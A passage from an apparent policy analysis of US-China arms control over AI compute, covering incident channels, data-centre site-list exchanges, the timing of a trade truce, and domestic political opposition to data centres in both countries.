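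The incident channel is a modest place to start. Each side could send an unannounced test message every month and record how long the other takes to answer. This would show whether the channel works and whether officials have the authority to use it, but it would provide no information about compute. The exchange of site lists that *The Closing Window* recommends would be the first measure directly related to a build-up. IFP's proposal to prepare verification in the dialogue could lead to that exchange, but neither government has announced that it will put this on the agenda.

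The timing of the trade truce makes verification talks harder. In September the two countries extended the truce by only two months, and it runs out in January. Officials who are trying to save it may prefer not to add a dispute over inspectors. They could also be tempted to exchange a vague statement on AI for a deal on soybeans or minerals, which would count as a success for both leaders even though the statement would contain nothing to verify.

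### Would people at home accept it?

In a Gallup poll cited by IFP, a supermajority of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area. IFP also says that fourteen states and many localities are considering moratoriums. New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and Texas has halted new grid approvals until it completes an audit. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

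This opposition makes a threat to expand less believable, although it also lends credibility to a promise to stop. Beijing could reasonably wait for American counties and state legislatures to block data centres, much as Moscow waited for protesters to stop NATO's missiles. IFP also worries about this and proposes guaranteed benefits for communities that accept data centres, such as direct payments and property-tax revenue. To link expansion to progress in the talks, Washington would have to persuade those communities to approve sites that it hoped to leave empty.

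People who oppose a local data centre also won't necessarily support an agreement with China. If they object to noise and electricity prices, they may not care whether Chinese inspectors can count the chips. Congress would probably have to impose a national ceiling over the industry's objections. The company employees who signed the July letter are more likely to support an agreement, but most of them work for firms whose plans depend on getting more compute.

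The Chinese public has no comparable power to block a policy. Local governments, technology companies and the armed forces may still resist giving up chips or admitting foreign inspectors, and outsiders can see little of these disputes. Xi could overrule them, as Gorbachev overruled his marshals, but he would do so only if he wanted an agreement.
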